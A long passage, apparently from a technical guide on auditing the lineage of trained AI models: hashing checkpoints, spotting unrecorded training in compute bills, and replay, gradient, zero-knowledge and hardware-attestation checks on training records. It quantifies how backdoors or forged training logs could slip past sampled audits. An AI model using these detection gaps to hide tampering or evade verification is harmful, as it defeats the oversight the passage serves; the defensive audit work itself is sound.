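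An openly declared outside model can also end the walk early, because its publisher may have signed the files without recording any lineage. CoSAI expects such gaps and recommends partial verification where it is still possible. The auditor can check the base model's files against its publisher's signed hashes and mark everything before that model as unknown.

An auditor can also ask the operator for a list of every commit in storage and compare it with the log. A commit missing from the log is worth investigating, but finding none proves little, because the operator produces the list and could omit commits from it.

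### Looking for missing stretches in compute records

An auditor can't find unrecorded training in the log, but can look for other traces of GPU use. A cloud provider's invoices are the best evidence because the operator doesn't write them. If the operator owns the cluster, the auditor has to rely on the job scheduler's records and perhaps on electricity bills.

On the 500 GPUs assumed earlier, 1,000 steps take 14 minutes, or 117 GPU-hours, and training up to C6 takes 700 GPU-hours. Suppose the provider billed 940 GPU-hours over the same period, excluding the fine-tuning of F1. The unexplained 240 GPU-hours would be enough for about 2,000 more steps. Those hours may have gone to a failed restart, evaluations, or machines that sat idle while an engineer replaced a faulty one. The auditor should ask which jobs used them and look for abandoned commits with matching times.

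This comparison can expose a hidden pretraining run, but it will miss small training runs. A run of 1,400 commits uses about 163,000 GPU-hours. An auditor who can account for those hours to within one percent could miss about 1,600 of them, which is enough for 14 commits. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on 20 million tokens takes one GPU about 35 minutes. An auditor could not detect so short a run from an invoice, though it can change how a model behaves.

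Intervals that are too short also deserve attention. If witnesses first sign C5 three minutes after C4, the operator either used nearly five times as many GPUs as usual or trained C5 earlier and held it back. The commit's environment field gives the number of GPUs, which should match the invoice.

### How many bytes to rehash

If somebody has altered a fraction β of a file's chunks, and the auditor checks l chunks at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chunk follows the same rule as Chrome's random audits of certificates:

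1 − (1 − β)^l

*Secure Cloud Storage Protocols with Data Dynamics Using Secure Network Coding Techniques* (2016) gives this formula for checking files on an untrusted server. With 1 percent of the chunks altered and 300 checked, the result is 95 percent. For smaller changes the chance drops quickly. The following figures are for a checkpoint with 26,700 chunks, and assume that the auditor never draws the same chunk twice:

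| Altered chunks | Share of the checkpoint | Chance that 300 random chunks include one | Random chunks needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 267 | 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 27 | 0.1% | 26% | About 2,800 |
| 3 | 0.01% | 3% | About 16,900 |
| 1 | 0.004% | 1% | About 25,400 |

A harmful change can be small enough for sampling to miss. *BADENGRAM* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) made a language model with 176 billion parameters misbehave by changing 0.019 percent of them. At 2 bytes per parameter, that is about 16 of 84,000 chunks, and a sample of 300 chunks would include a changed one about 6 percent of the time.

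Such a sample saves little time on the example checkpoint. Rehashing all 112 GB takes 56 seconds at 2 GB per second, a speed that requires fast enough storage and about eight processor cores at the slowest hashing rate mentioned earlier. Checking only 300 chunks, or 1.26 GB, saves the auditor less than a minute. An auditor who opens a checkpoint should therefore rehash all of it and use sampling only to decide which checkpoints to open.

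In *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts*, Tadi, Gopalachari and colleagues (2026) measured a similar trade-off. They stored up to 10,000 objects in a cloud-style store and put only the Merkle root on a blockchain, where the storage provider could not alter it. Their auditor downloads an object, recomputes the root using a short proof and classifies the object as intact, modified or missing. Each tree leaf includes the object's name, so swapping two genuine objects also causes a mismatch. A full audit of 10,000 objects took 14.3 seconds, while downloading them without auditing would have taken 13.5 seconds. Auditing a sample of 100 took about 0.15 seconds.

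The system found all 2,205 modified and 830 deleted objects in its tests of multiple changes, with no false alarms. A sound hash function makes this nearly inevitable, so the result mainly shows that the program works. The tests ran on a local store and a local blockchain, and the timings provide little information about performance on 112 GB checkpoints.

### Choosing which checkpoints to read

In every audit, the auditor should rehash F1, its parent C4, the checkpoints on either side of every restart or return, and any checkpoint whose test results the operator has published. The auditor can sample the remaining checkpoints at random.

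Reading all 1,400 checkpoints of a long run takes about 22 hours at 2 GB per second. Reading a random sample of 300 takes 4.7 hours. If 14 checkpoints are damaged, the sample has a 97 percent chance of including at least one of them, but if only one is damaged, the chance of including it is 21 percent. For a serious investigation, reading every checkpoint seems worth the extra 17 hours. *FlashNext-RL* reports checkpoints of 923 GB, and sampling is more attractive at that size because reading 1,400 of them would take seven and a half days.

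The operator shouldn't be able to predict the selection. The auditor can seed the random choice with the hash of the anchored head and a public random value drawn after the head is anchored, such as a lottery result. Anyone can then repeat the draw, which also protects the auditor from accusations of picking the worst cases.

Tadi and colleagues include in their threat model a provider that returns correct data to some requests and altered data to others. The auditor should therefore read the checkpoints through the same account and network path as the training job. If the operator fetches the requested files and hands them over on a disk, the hashes show only that somebody still has good copies.

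Error-correcting codes can make sampling much better at detecting lost data. *An Efficient Secure Distributed Cloud Storage for Append-only Data* (2018) summarises earlier research in which the owner adds redundancy before uploading, so a server has to damage many blocks before any original block becomes unrecoverable. Suppose the operator encodes each checkpoint so that any 90 percent of the stored chunks can rebuild it, which adds about 12 GB per checkpoint. To make one original chunk unrecoverable, an attacker then has to damage more than 10 percent of the stored chunks, and 300 random checks would almost certainly find some of the damage.

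The redundancy doesn't help if the loading program accepts even one chunk without hashing it, because an attacker can plant altered weights in that chunk.

### Checking the weights in use

A perfect archive is of limited value if the servers run a different checkpoint. CoSAI recommends checking a model right after downloading it and again just before loading it into memory.

The loading software should also look for files that the manifest doesn't list. An extra adapter or a small program in the model's folder could change the model's behaviour while every listed hash still matched.

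Fogel and colleagues tested such a check before loading their 176-billion-parameter model. It accepted the original files and rejected the altered ones.

In the example, the served files probably won't match F1's checkpoint, because the checkpoint holds 112 GB and a server may load only 14 GB of 16-bit weights. If the operator recorded the conversion to 16 bits as a separate commit with F1 as its parent, the auditor can compare the served files with that commit's manifest. Otherwise the auditor has to read F1's 28 GB of full-precision weights, repeat the conversion and hash the result.

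Weights that match F1 still need an approval that refers to F1. The two signatures on log entry 7 should refer to f₁, and the test results supporting the decision should cite its manifest root. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording the exact benchmark versions used to evaluate a release, its licence and intended use, and any waivers, which are decisions to go ahead despite a rule or a known problem. An auditor with little time should start with the waivers, since they show where the operator knowingly departed from its own rules.

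The pointer log may not be enough to establish which model answered a particular user. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose chatbot, switched on for only some users, gives a customer unsuitable mortgage advice. Months later, investigators need to know which version served that customer, with which instructions and settings, and whether engineers had applied an emergency fix. In many companies this information is scattered across configuration files, several logging tools and email threads. The log can show that "chat" pointed to F1 on the day in question, but the auditor still needs the deployment records.

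Large services run many copies of a model, and some may be out of date. If 10 of 1,000 servers have the wrong weights, the auditor has to check about 260 to have a 95 percent chance of finding one. A better method is for each server to hash its model at every load and log the result. The auditor then restarts a few randomly chosen servers to check whether the logged hashes are accurate.

### What a mismatch may mean

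Most mismatches will probably have dull causes. The auditor needs a next check that can separate these from an attack:

| Symptom | Innocent explanation | Hostile explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing parent: C4 names c₃, but storage has no such commit | The garbage collector deleted it, or a backup was incomplete | Someone removed C3 to hide its training data | Search the log, outside copies and backups for c₃; read the deletion records |
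| Valid commit absent from the log: storage holds a second commit for step 6,000 | A crash or a lost race between two jobs left it behind | The operator trained a secret branch | Match its time to a job; search for later models that descend from it |
| Two heads: the auditor and a customer hold different roots | One head is simply older | The operator shows different histories to different readers | Request a consistency proof; if both heads have the same size, the operator has no innocent way to reconcile them |
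| Unexplained rollback: "main" moves from C6 to C4 without a reason | Engineers reacted to a fault and skipped the paperwork | A thief used a permitted key, or an insider wants C5 and C6 forgotten | Compare the time with hardware alarms and the loss; ask each signer separately |
| Unreadable chunk | A disk failed, or a court ordered the removal | Someone destroyed evidence | Try other copies and hash them; look for a removal notice; see whether the damage is confined to one checkpoint |
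| GPU-hours without a commit | Failed jobs, evaluations, idle machines | Unrecorded training | Ask for the job list and the output of each job |
| Served weights differ from F1 | Conversion to another format, or a delayed update | Somebody swapped the model | Repeat the conversion; find out which tensors differ |

Before asking the operator for an explanation, the auditor should save the signed heads and have the garbage collector switched off, so that routine cleanup doesn't delete the evidence.

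Several symptoms together can be stronger evidence than any one alone. One unreadable chunk in C3 is probably a disk fault. That explanation becomes less likely if C3 also names the disputed dataset and the damage appeared the day after the auditor announced the visit. The auditor should still report exactly which bytes are missing and leave the question of motive to people who can question witnesses.

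### What audit laws require

Illinois will require independent audits of large AI developers, but the audits don't have to cover checkpoint lineage. Starting in 2028, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, enacted as SB 315, requires an outside auditor to check each year whether a developer complies with Section 10 of the act. The requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Section 10 covers the developer's published safety framework, transparency reports and related duties. It doesn't mention checkpoint histories or parent commits, and it doesn't require developers to keep intermediate weights.

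A lineage record could still help a developer comply. The count of operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so working out a model's total requires knowing what it descends from. The example run's 1,400 commits of training use about 2.4 × 10²³ operations, far below the limit. The framework also has to describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes by insiders and outsiders, and a witnessed log would be good evidence of that protection. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, which could include any lineage record.

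According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), California and New York have no audit duty comparable to Illinois's. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Ojewale and colleagues cite Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which concerns automatic logs for high-risk systems. Regulators are to use these logs to verify that a system operated as intended. The logs record what a finished system does, so an operator could keep them in full without recording which checkpoint the system came from.

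### Auditors who may not copy the weights

Model weights are valuable, and few operators will let an auditor leave with them. The Illinois General Assembly allows developers to restrict note-taking and copying, and to insist that auditors review material on the premises. A hash check can work within such limits. The auditor brings the anchored root, which fits on a slip of paper, and leaves with a result of a few words:

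1. The auditor supplies a small hashing program, and the operator's security staff inspect it.
2. Both sides install it on a computer without a network connection.
3. The computer reads the checkpoint and calculates its root.
4. The auditor compares the result with the root from the anchored commit.
5. Both sides sign a statement of what they compared, and the operator keeps or destroys the computer's disk.

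The computer is the weak point, because if it belongs to the operator, someone could have altered it to display the expected root regardless of what it reads. An auditor should therefore bring their own computer, or at least choose one at random from several the operator offers. The auditor can also flip one bit in a copied chunk and check that the program reports an error, though this only catches crude fakes.

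The list of chunk hashes reveals practically nothing about the weights to someone who has never seen them, but someone who holds a suspected stolen copy could use the list to confirm its identity. If the operator worries about this, the auditor can take only the root hash away.

*Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, describes a protocol that lets a client verify that a server still has a file without retrieving it. Before uploading the file, the client calculates a cryptographic tag for each block. Later it names some random blocks, and the server combines them and their tags into one short answer. The client keeps only a small amount of information, which doesn't grow with the size of the file.

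This method suits an operator that wants to check its cloud provider. It is less useful to an auditor who doubts the operator, because whoever holds the secret key for the tags can also create valid tags for false data. An independent party would have to tag each checkpoint when the run saves it, which requires access to the weights at that moment. The method also checks only a random sample of chunks, so it detects the loss of many chunks much more reliably than a change to one.

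### What to keep, and what deletion takes away

The audit depends on files that somebody decided to keep. Without deduplication, 500 checkpoints of the example model take up 56 TB, while their commits and manifests add less than half a gigabyte.

| What the operator keeps | Storage for 500 checkpoints | What an auditor can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 56 TB | Rehash and test any checkpoint; repeat any 1,000 steps |
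| All weights, and the full state of every tenth checkpoint | 18.2 TB | Rehash and test the weights of any checkpoint; repeat training from every tenth |
| Every tenth checkpoint in full | 5.6 TB | Rehash, test and restart from every tenth |
| Only commits and manifests | 0.43 GB | Check the order, parents and recorded inputs; recognise a recovered copy |

Keeping all the weights and a tenth of the optimizer states seems a good compromise. It works best if the operator cuts each tensor into its own chunks, because deleting optimizer values that share a chunk with weights would damage the weights. With separate chunks, the software can delete only the optimizer's, and a Merkle proof still connects every remaining chunk to the original root.

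Once all the chunks of C3 are gone, the auditor can still use C3's commit to recognise a backup. Without a backup, nobody can search the weights for a backdoor or run a new safety test on them. The auditor also can't tell whether the manifest ever described a working model, since 26,700 hashes of random data would look the same.

The operator should decide which checkpoints it may delete before it has a motive to hide any of them. On the first day, it could log a retention rule that requires it to keep every tenth checkpoint, every released model and the parent of each branch. It then logs each deletion in a separate entry that names the commit and the rule. If C3 disappears without such an entry a week after a lawsuit, the auditor has a definite breach to investigate.

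How long to keep the checkpoints behind a released model is harder to settle. The Illinois General Assembly requires developers to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. The same period would make sense for the checkpoints, because questions about the report may well lead to questions about the weights.

Training batches need a retention rule too, unless the loading software can regenerate them from the dataset and the shuffling seed. At 4 billion tokens per 1,000 steps and 4 bytes per token, the batches for 500 commits take up 8 TB.

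## Testing whether the recorded training took place

An operator can pass the whole audit with a false account of the training. If the run used a forbidden dataset from step 4,001 onwards, the operator can name a permitted one when first writing C5, then sign and anchor the commit as usual. The compute records also match the false account, because training on the forbidden dataset takes as many GPU-hours as training on the permitted one.

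To expose a false training record, the auditor has to check it against the computation. The most direct way is to load checkpoint C4, repeat steps 4,001 to 5,000 with the batches listed in C5's record, and see whether the result is C5. Other methods include recording each update as it happens, proving mathematically that the arithmetic was done correctly, and using hardware that signs a statement of which software it ran.

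### Repeating randomly chosen segments

Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021 as a direct test of whether the recorded training took place. The trainer keeps intermediate checkpoints and a list of the data used between them, and a verifier repeats some of the training steps to check the record. In 2022 two groups of researchers showed that a forger could construct logs that passed this check using less computation than honest training requires.

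*SciCheck* adapts the idea for scientists who check each other's models. Before training, the scientist posts a blueprint that fixes the dataset, architecture and settings. The check then works as follows:

1. The scientist divides the run into segments of 50 steps and saves the state at the start of each one, the list of batches, and the weights at the end.
2. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), the scientist combines these records into a Merkle tree and posts the root to a ledger.
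3. A random value that didn't exist before the commitment, such as the hash of the ledger's next block, selects the segments to check.
4. The scientist keeps the selected segments and deletes the rest.
5. The verifier loads the start of each selected segment, repeats its 50 steps and compares the result with the committed weights.

If w is the starting point, w′ the committed end and ŵ the verifier's own result, the error is

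e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

The error is 0 for an exact match and 1 if a forger skipped the segment and committed the same weights twice. The verifier sets the tolerance to ten times the largest error they find when repeating segments of a run of their own.

A second check compares the gradients' statistics with those from the verifier's run to find anomalies. For example, flipping the signs of a share s of the gradient's entries reduces one of these statistics to about (1 − 2s)² of its normal value. But the scientist supplies the statistics and can copy them from an honest stretch of training. None of the three detectors tested distinguished such runs from honest ones much better than chance.

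The team did 2,700 training runs on three kinds of small network, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. Some of the simulated cheats flipped gradient signs, some corrupted the training data, and some skipped 10, 30 or 50 percent of the steps and invented the record. The team reports F1 scores, which combine the share of cheats caught with the share of rejections that were correct. A perfect check scores 1, and rejecting every run would score 0.40 here.

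| Network | F1 score | Honest runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier | 0.966 | None |
| Image classifier | 0.906 | 4.4% |
| Autoencoder | 0.976 | None |

The method rejected every run with flipped signs or corrupted data. It accepted 31 to 47 percent of the runs with 10 percent of the steps missing, because the ten selected segments often included none of the missing steps.

Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as retraining the model, mostly for the verifier's reference run. Repeating the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. This replay alone did as well as both checks together for two of the networks and slightly better for the third. An auditor could therefore drop the statistical check and calibrate the tolerance on a few segments instead of a complete run, so verification should take far less computing. Committing one epoch at a time also reduced checkpoint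 storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

### How many segments to repeat

Sampling segments follows the same rule as sampling chunks. If a forger invented a share s of the segments, the chance that k draws include at least one of them is at least

1 − (1 − s)^k

With 5 percent of the segments invented and 59 draws, this comes to 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95 percent. For a run with 1,400 commits, an auditor could treat the 1,000 steps between two commits as one segment, which takes 117 GPU-hours to repeat:

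| Invented segments | Draws for a 95% chance | GPU-hours | Share of the original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 (10%) | 29 | 3,400 | 2% |
| 70 (5%) | 59 | 6,900 | 4% |
| 14 (1%) | At most 299 | 34,900 | 21% |
| 1 | 1,330 | 155,000 | 95% |

Checking randomly drawn segments is a practical way to find a large deception, such as a forbidden dataset that the operator used for a tenth of the run, but it is likely to miss a backdoor planted in a single segment. In the team's own tests, ten draws would have included any given segment only 1.5 to 12 percent of the time.

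The bound also holds only if the forger can't see the draws before committing the whole run. If the verifier announces a fixed total of 59 draws and reveals them epoch by epoch, the forger can safely invent everything after the 59th draw. *SciCheck* suggests selecting each segment independently with a fixed probability, which for the example run would be 4.2 percent. The tests didn't include this rule or a working ledger. The software chose the segments when each run started, but this made no difference because the simulated forgers ignored the choice.

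The tests also didn't include the forgeries that defeated proof-of-learning. Fixing the dataset in advance and anchoring a commit every 14 minutes should make those forgeries harder, because both measures leave the forger less freedom and less time. Nobody has shown this for a large model.

A forger could also commit genuine segments from one run and submit the model from another, because the published protocol doesn't check that the segments join up. A lineage record already prevents this, because a checkpoint such as C5 is both the end of one segment and the start of the next, and the released model has to descend from the last commit.

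### When an honest replay doesn't match

An honest replay can end with slightly different weights because of rounding differences, so the verifier needs a tolerance, which a forger can try to exploit. For the image classifier in *SciCheck*, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. In one accepted forgery, the verifier had selected a segment with 35 genuine steps and 15 invented ones. The segment's error was 0.58, below that verifier's tolerance of 0.65.

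If the training software is fully deterministic, an auditor with the same software and type of GPU can demand an exact match. Otherwise it matters what the auditor compares. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares gradients instead of weights, for customers who pay a provider to fine-tune a model. The provider commits to a checkpoint at the end of every training interval, and a committee repeats a random selection of the intervals. For each one, the committee calculates the gradient on the same batch at its own final weights and at the provider's, then compares the two.

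OVIG sorts the differences between the two gradients by size and checks them at many percentiles, so averaging can't hide a large change in a few entries. To set the limits, the team ran honest training on ten types of GPU from NVIDIA and AMD, took the largest differences and, for the attack tests, tripled them. Even without the tripling, limits set from the first 100 steps rejected at most 0.43 percent of the next 3,000 honest steps. Reusing limits on a different dataset raised the rejection rate to as much as 1.1 percent.

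Changing a single word fragment in the training text produced gradient differences about 700 times the limit on Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model. This is encouraging for an auditor who suspects that a record's data field is false.

The team also simulated an attacker who knows the limits and changes the training just enough to stay within them. The attacker tried to flip the model's answer on 100 examples where its first and second choices were nearly tied. The table shows how often this succeeded against a simpler check that measures only the distance between the two sets of weights:

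| Model | 1 step between checkpoints | 100 steps | 400 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2% | 5% | 11% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 13% | 31% | 100% |
| ResNet | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The attack never succeeded against the gradient check. An auditor of the example run, which has 1,000 steps between commits, should therefore not rely on distance alone. However, the attacker used only one method, adding a gradient that favoured the wrong answer. The team also excluded attacks on the optimizer state, which matters for a run that uses Adam.

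The perfect detection rate applies only to intervals that the committee repeats. In the recommended setting it repeats 5 percent of them, so a provider who manipulates one interval has a 95 percent chance of escaping detection. To compensate, OVIG requires a deposit, about $493 in the paper's example, which the provider forfeits if the committee finds a deviation. The deposit may deter a provider who wants to save on electricity, but it won't deter a government that wants a backdoor.

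Su and colleagues estimate that verification adds 14.3 percent to the computation, excluding the initial calibration. The estimate is for a million training steps that adjust 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's parameters.

### Recording and testing every update

Liu and Sharma avoid storing a checkpoint for every segment. Besides fingerprinting every update, their system, Witnesses, immediately repeats about 1 percent of them on the trainer's own machine:

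1. The program records the fingerprints of the batch and of the model's state before and after the update.
2. A hash of these records decides whether to test the update, so the trainer has to commit to the result first.
3. If the update is selected, the program restores the earlier state, runs the declared update again and compares the results.
4. The program signs the record and adds it to a hash-chained log, which the paper calls a tape. It uses each signing key only once.

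The declared update is a compiled program that can read only its listed inputs. The system also limits the program's size, since a trainer could otherwise hide a whole dataset inside it.

Hashing all the weights at every step would take too long. Witnesses instead multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed set of random vectors and hashes the much smaller result, called a sketch. With l vectors, any change that leaves the sketch intact must alter at least l + 1 numbers in a row of the matrix, so an attacker can't hide a change to only a few weights.

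The program also hashes every short stretch of the training text. An auditor with a copy of the forbidden dataset can search the tape for hashes of its text and determine whether the recorded training used it. The other methods here don't allow this. But anyone who gets the tape can also search it for any text they suspect was used.

If an operator changes the data in 300 updates, the program has a 95 percent chance of testing at least one of them. If the operator changes only one update, the chance is 1 percent. The verifier also has to count abandoned runs as failures. Otherwise, an operator who altered 300 updates would need only about 20 attempts, on average, to get a run in which none of them was tested.

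Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters. At the largest size, the overheads were up to 19 percent in time and 11 percent in memory. They measured these on two GPUs with 100 million tokens of text, so the figures are weak evidence of the overheads for a run on 500 GPUs. On a model with 100 million parameters, the system almost always detected data changes large enough for known poisoning attacks.

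The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. When the program tests an update, it compares the sketch, the full optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight. If an attacker changes the weights but leaves the sketch and optimizer state intact, only that one weight can reveal it. For the smallest possible change to a model with N parameters, the guaranteed chance of detection per update is

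0.01 × (l + 1) / N

With 100 vectors and 2.02 billion parameters, this is about one in two billion. A change that small may be harmless. Liu and Sharma also tried to alter a finished model's answers without changing its sketch, but the sketch still revealed every altered model they report. This result is reassuring, but it covers only one method of attack on one small model.

### Can the trainer forge the recording program?

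The recording program runs on a computer that the trainer controls, so the verifier can check the record on a single processor core without GPUs. But a trainer who extracts the signing key could forge any record, including invented fingerprints and passing test results.

Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer controls the training script, memory and storage, but can't forge, copy or modify the part of the program that signs. They protect that part with obfuscation, which scrambles the program so that its owner can't easily understand it or find the keys.

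This is a weak basis for an audit of a determined operator, who can study the program for months and has to succeed only once. The method comes from white-box cryptography, which tries to hide keys in software that the attacker can inspect. Liu and Sharma cite a well-known white-box version of the AES cipher, but in 2004 cryptographers published a way to extract its key. Their own program may be harder to break, but they offer no proof that it is. Parts of it share a Python process with the trainer's code, and Liu and Sharma call their protection against tampering there "best-effort".

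The proofs assume something stronger than obfuscation, such as a virtual machine that produces a zero-knowledge proof of everything it runs. The practical version uses obfuscation because it is faster. The low overhead therefore applies only to the obfuscated version, and nobody has yet measured the overhead with the stronger protection.

Witnesses is mainly meant for research groups that want to show they didn't train on the test questions, and it seems well suited to them. If an operator is under suspicion, an auditor should still rerun some training segments on independent machines.

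### Proving the arithmetic

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation followed given rules without revealing its private inputs. The trainer expresses each update as a large system of equations and produces a short certificate that anyone can check. *zkDL* (2023) presents itself as the first such proof for deep learning training. Liu and Sharma quote a time of less than a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters.

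Later work focuses on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small adapter. *VeriLoRA* (2025) lets a verifier check that the fine-tuning followed the procedure without seeing the model's parameters or the training data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* also proves that every batch came from a committed dataset and that the trainer kept to quotas, such as a limit on one type of data. It combines the proofs of individual steps into one certificate of 4 to 6 MB, which takes less than 0.2 seconds to check.

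Producing the proof takes much longer, at 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step. If a step covers 2,048 tokens, fine-tuning on 20 million tokens takes nearly 9,800 steps, and proving them one after another would take two to three and a half days. The training takes about 35 minutes on one GPU. Several machines could share the work, but the proof would still use around 80 to 145 times as much total computing time as the training. These figures need independent confirmation, particularly since the preprint's survey of related work covers Wi-Fi sensing and other unrelated subjects.

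The trainer also has to plan for the proof in advance, so an operator can't produce one for C1 to C6 after an ordinary run. Proof systems use whole numbers, so the method replaces ordinary arithmetic with approximations, which increased the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2 to 3 percent.

According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), the proof also fails to hide the training procedure, which becomes public because the verification program contains it. For many companies, this procedure is a trade secret.

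Proofs that require less computation also verify less. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes one that shows only that a committed checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chooses. The computation it requires doesn't depend on the number of training steps, but it can't reveal training on a forbidden dataset.

### Training on protected hardware

Protected processors like those REBOUND uses can also sign an attestation, a statement that contains the hash of the program they run. In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) of Intel, which makes such processors, use attestations to document a model's whole history. Each stage, from data preparation to deployment, produces a signed record of its inputs, software and output. A separate transparency service stores the records, and a verifier compares them with the expected software and sequence of stages.

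If the approved training program ran in the protected area, read the dataset with the listed hash, and wrote C5, the operator can't attach a false data field to C5 afterwards. But the program can still contain a mistake, and the dataset's description can be misleading.

Atlas assumes that the hardware works correctly and that the transparency service is honest. It excludes physical attacks and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signs such as timing or power use. These exclusions are reasonable when a company rents machines from a cloud provider and mainly fears a dishonest administrator, but more worrying when the auditor suspects the operator and the machines are in the operator's own building.

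The case studies in Atlas fine-tune the small language model BERT and a model that ranks search results. For larger models, Spoczynski and colleagues cite Chrapek and others, who measured an overhead below 10 percent for models such as Llama 2 on protected Intel processors. That measurement doesn't establish the overhead of pretraining on hundreds of GPUs.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it shows | Who or what must be trustworthy | Extra cost | Largest test |
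|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SciCheck* | The selected segments lead to the committed weights, within a tolerance | The verifier and the random draw | 0.5 to 1.3 further retrainings beyond one | 500,000 parameters |
| OVIG | The selected intervals contain no deviation visible in the gradients | Most of the committee; the calibration | 14.3% more computation, by estimate | Attacks: 24.9 million trained parameters in a 4-billion-parameter model |
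| Witnesses | The recorded updates probably followed the declared program | The recording program | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 2.02 billion parameters |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning* | Every update followed the rules, within an allowed error | The cryptography and the equations | 17 to 31 seconds of proving per step | Small adapters, up to LoRA rank 16 |
| Atlas | Approved software produced the output from the listed inputs | The hardware and the transparency service | Below 10% in related work | Fine-tuning of BERT and a ranking model |

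Replaying random segments on the auditor's own machines seems the best way today to check the pretraining of a model with 7 billion parameters. It doesn't rely on a secret inside the operator's computers, and replaying 59 segments takes about 4 percent of the original computation. Nobody has tested it at this size, so the auditor should first measure how far honest replays drift. Attestation is a useful addition if the operator rents its machines. Zero-knowledge proofs are more realistic for a small adapter, where a customer can't see the data and is willing to wait.

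### What the storage layer must keep

The choice of method determines which files the operator can delete. These are estimates for a run with 1,400 commits:

| Method | What to keep | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Replay, with a draw after each commit | The newest two checkpoints until the draw, then the selected segments and their batches | 9 TB for 59 segments |
| Replay or gradient check, with one draw at the end | Every checkpoint and batch until the audit | 180 TB |
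| Fingerprints of every update | The first and released checkpoints and the searchable tape | 45 TB at 8 bytes per text hash |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The starting model, the result, the dataset commitment and the certificate | A few megabytes besides the models |
| Attestation | The signed statements, the manufacturer's certificates and the approved software | Probably a few gigabytes |

Drawing after each commit saves most of the space, but the operator must not delete anything until the commit is anchored and the draw is done. The garbage collector should therefore wait for a log entry recording the draw's result. Storage is less of a problem for OVIG's small fine-tuning job, where saving the trained parameters every 2,000 steps takes 46.5 GiB, compared with 90.6 TiB at every step.

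The tape is large because it contains a hash for nearly every token. At 8 bytes each, these hashes take up twice as much space as the training text, which uses 4 bytes per token. An operator could keep only one hash per batch, but an auditor would then need the batches themselves to search for a forbidden passage.

A commit should include the hash of any tape, certificate or attestation that exists when the software writes it. The result of a replay comes later, so it belongs in a new log entry that names the commit. For replays, the operator also has to keep the calibration measurements and the software image itself. An auditor can use the hash in the commit to identify the right image, but needs the image to run the replay.
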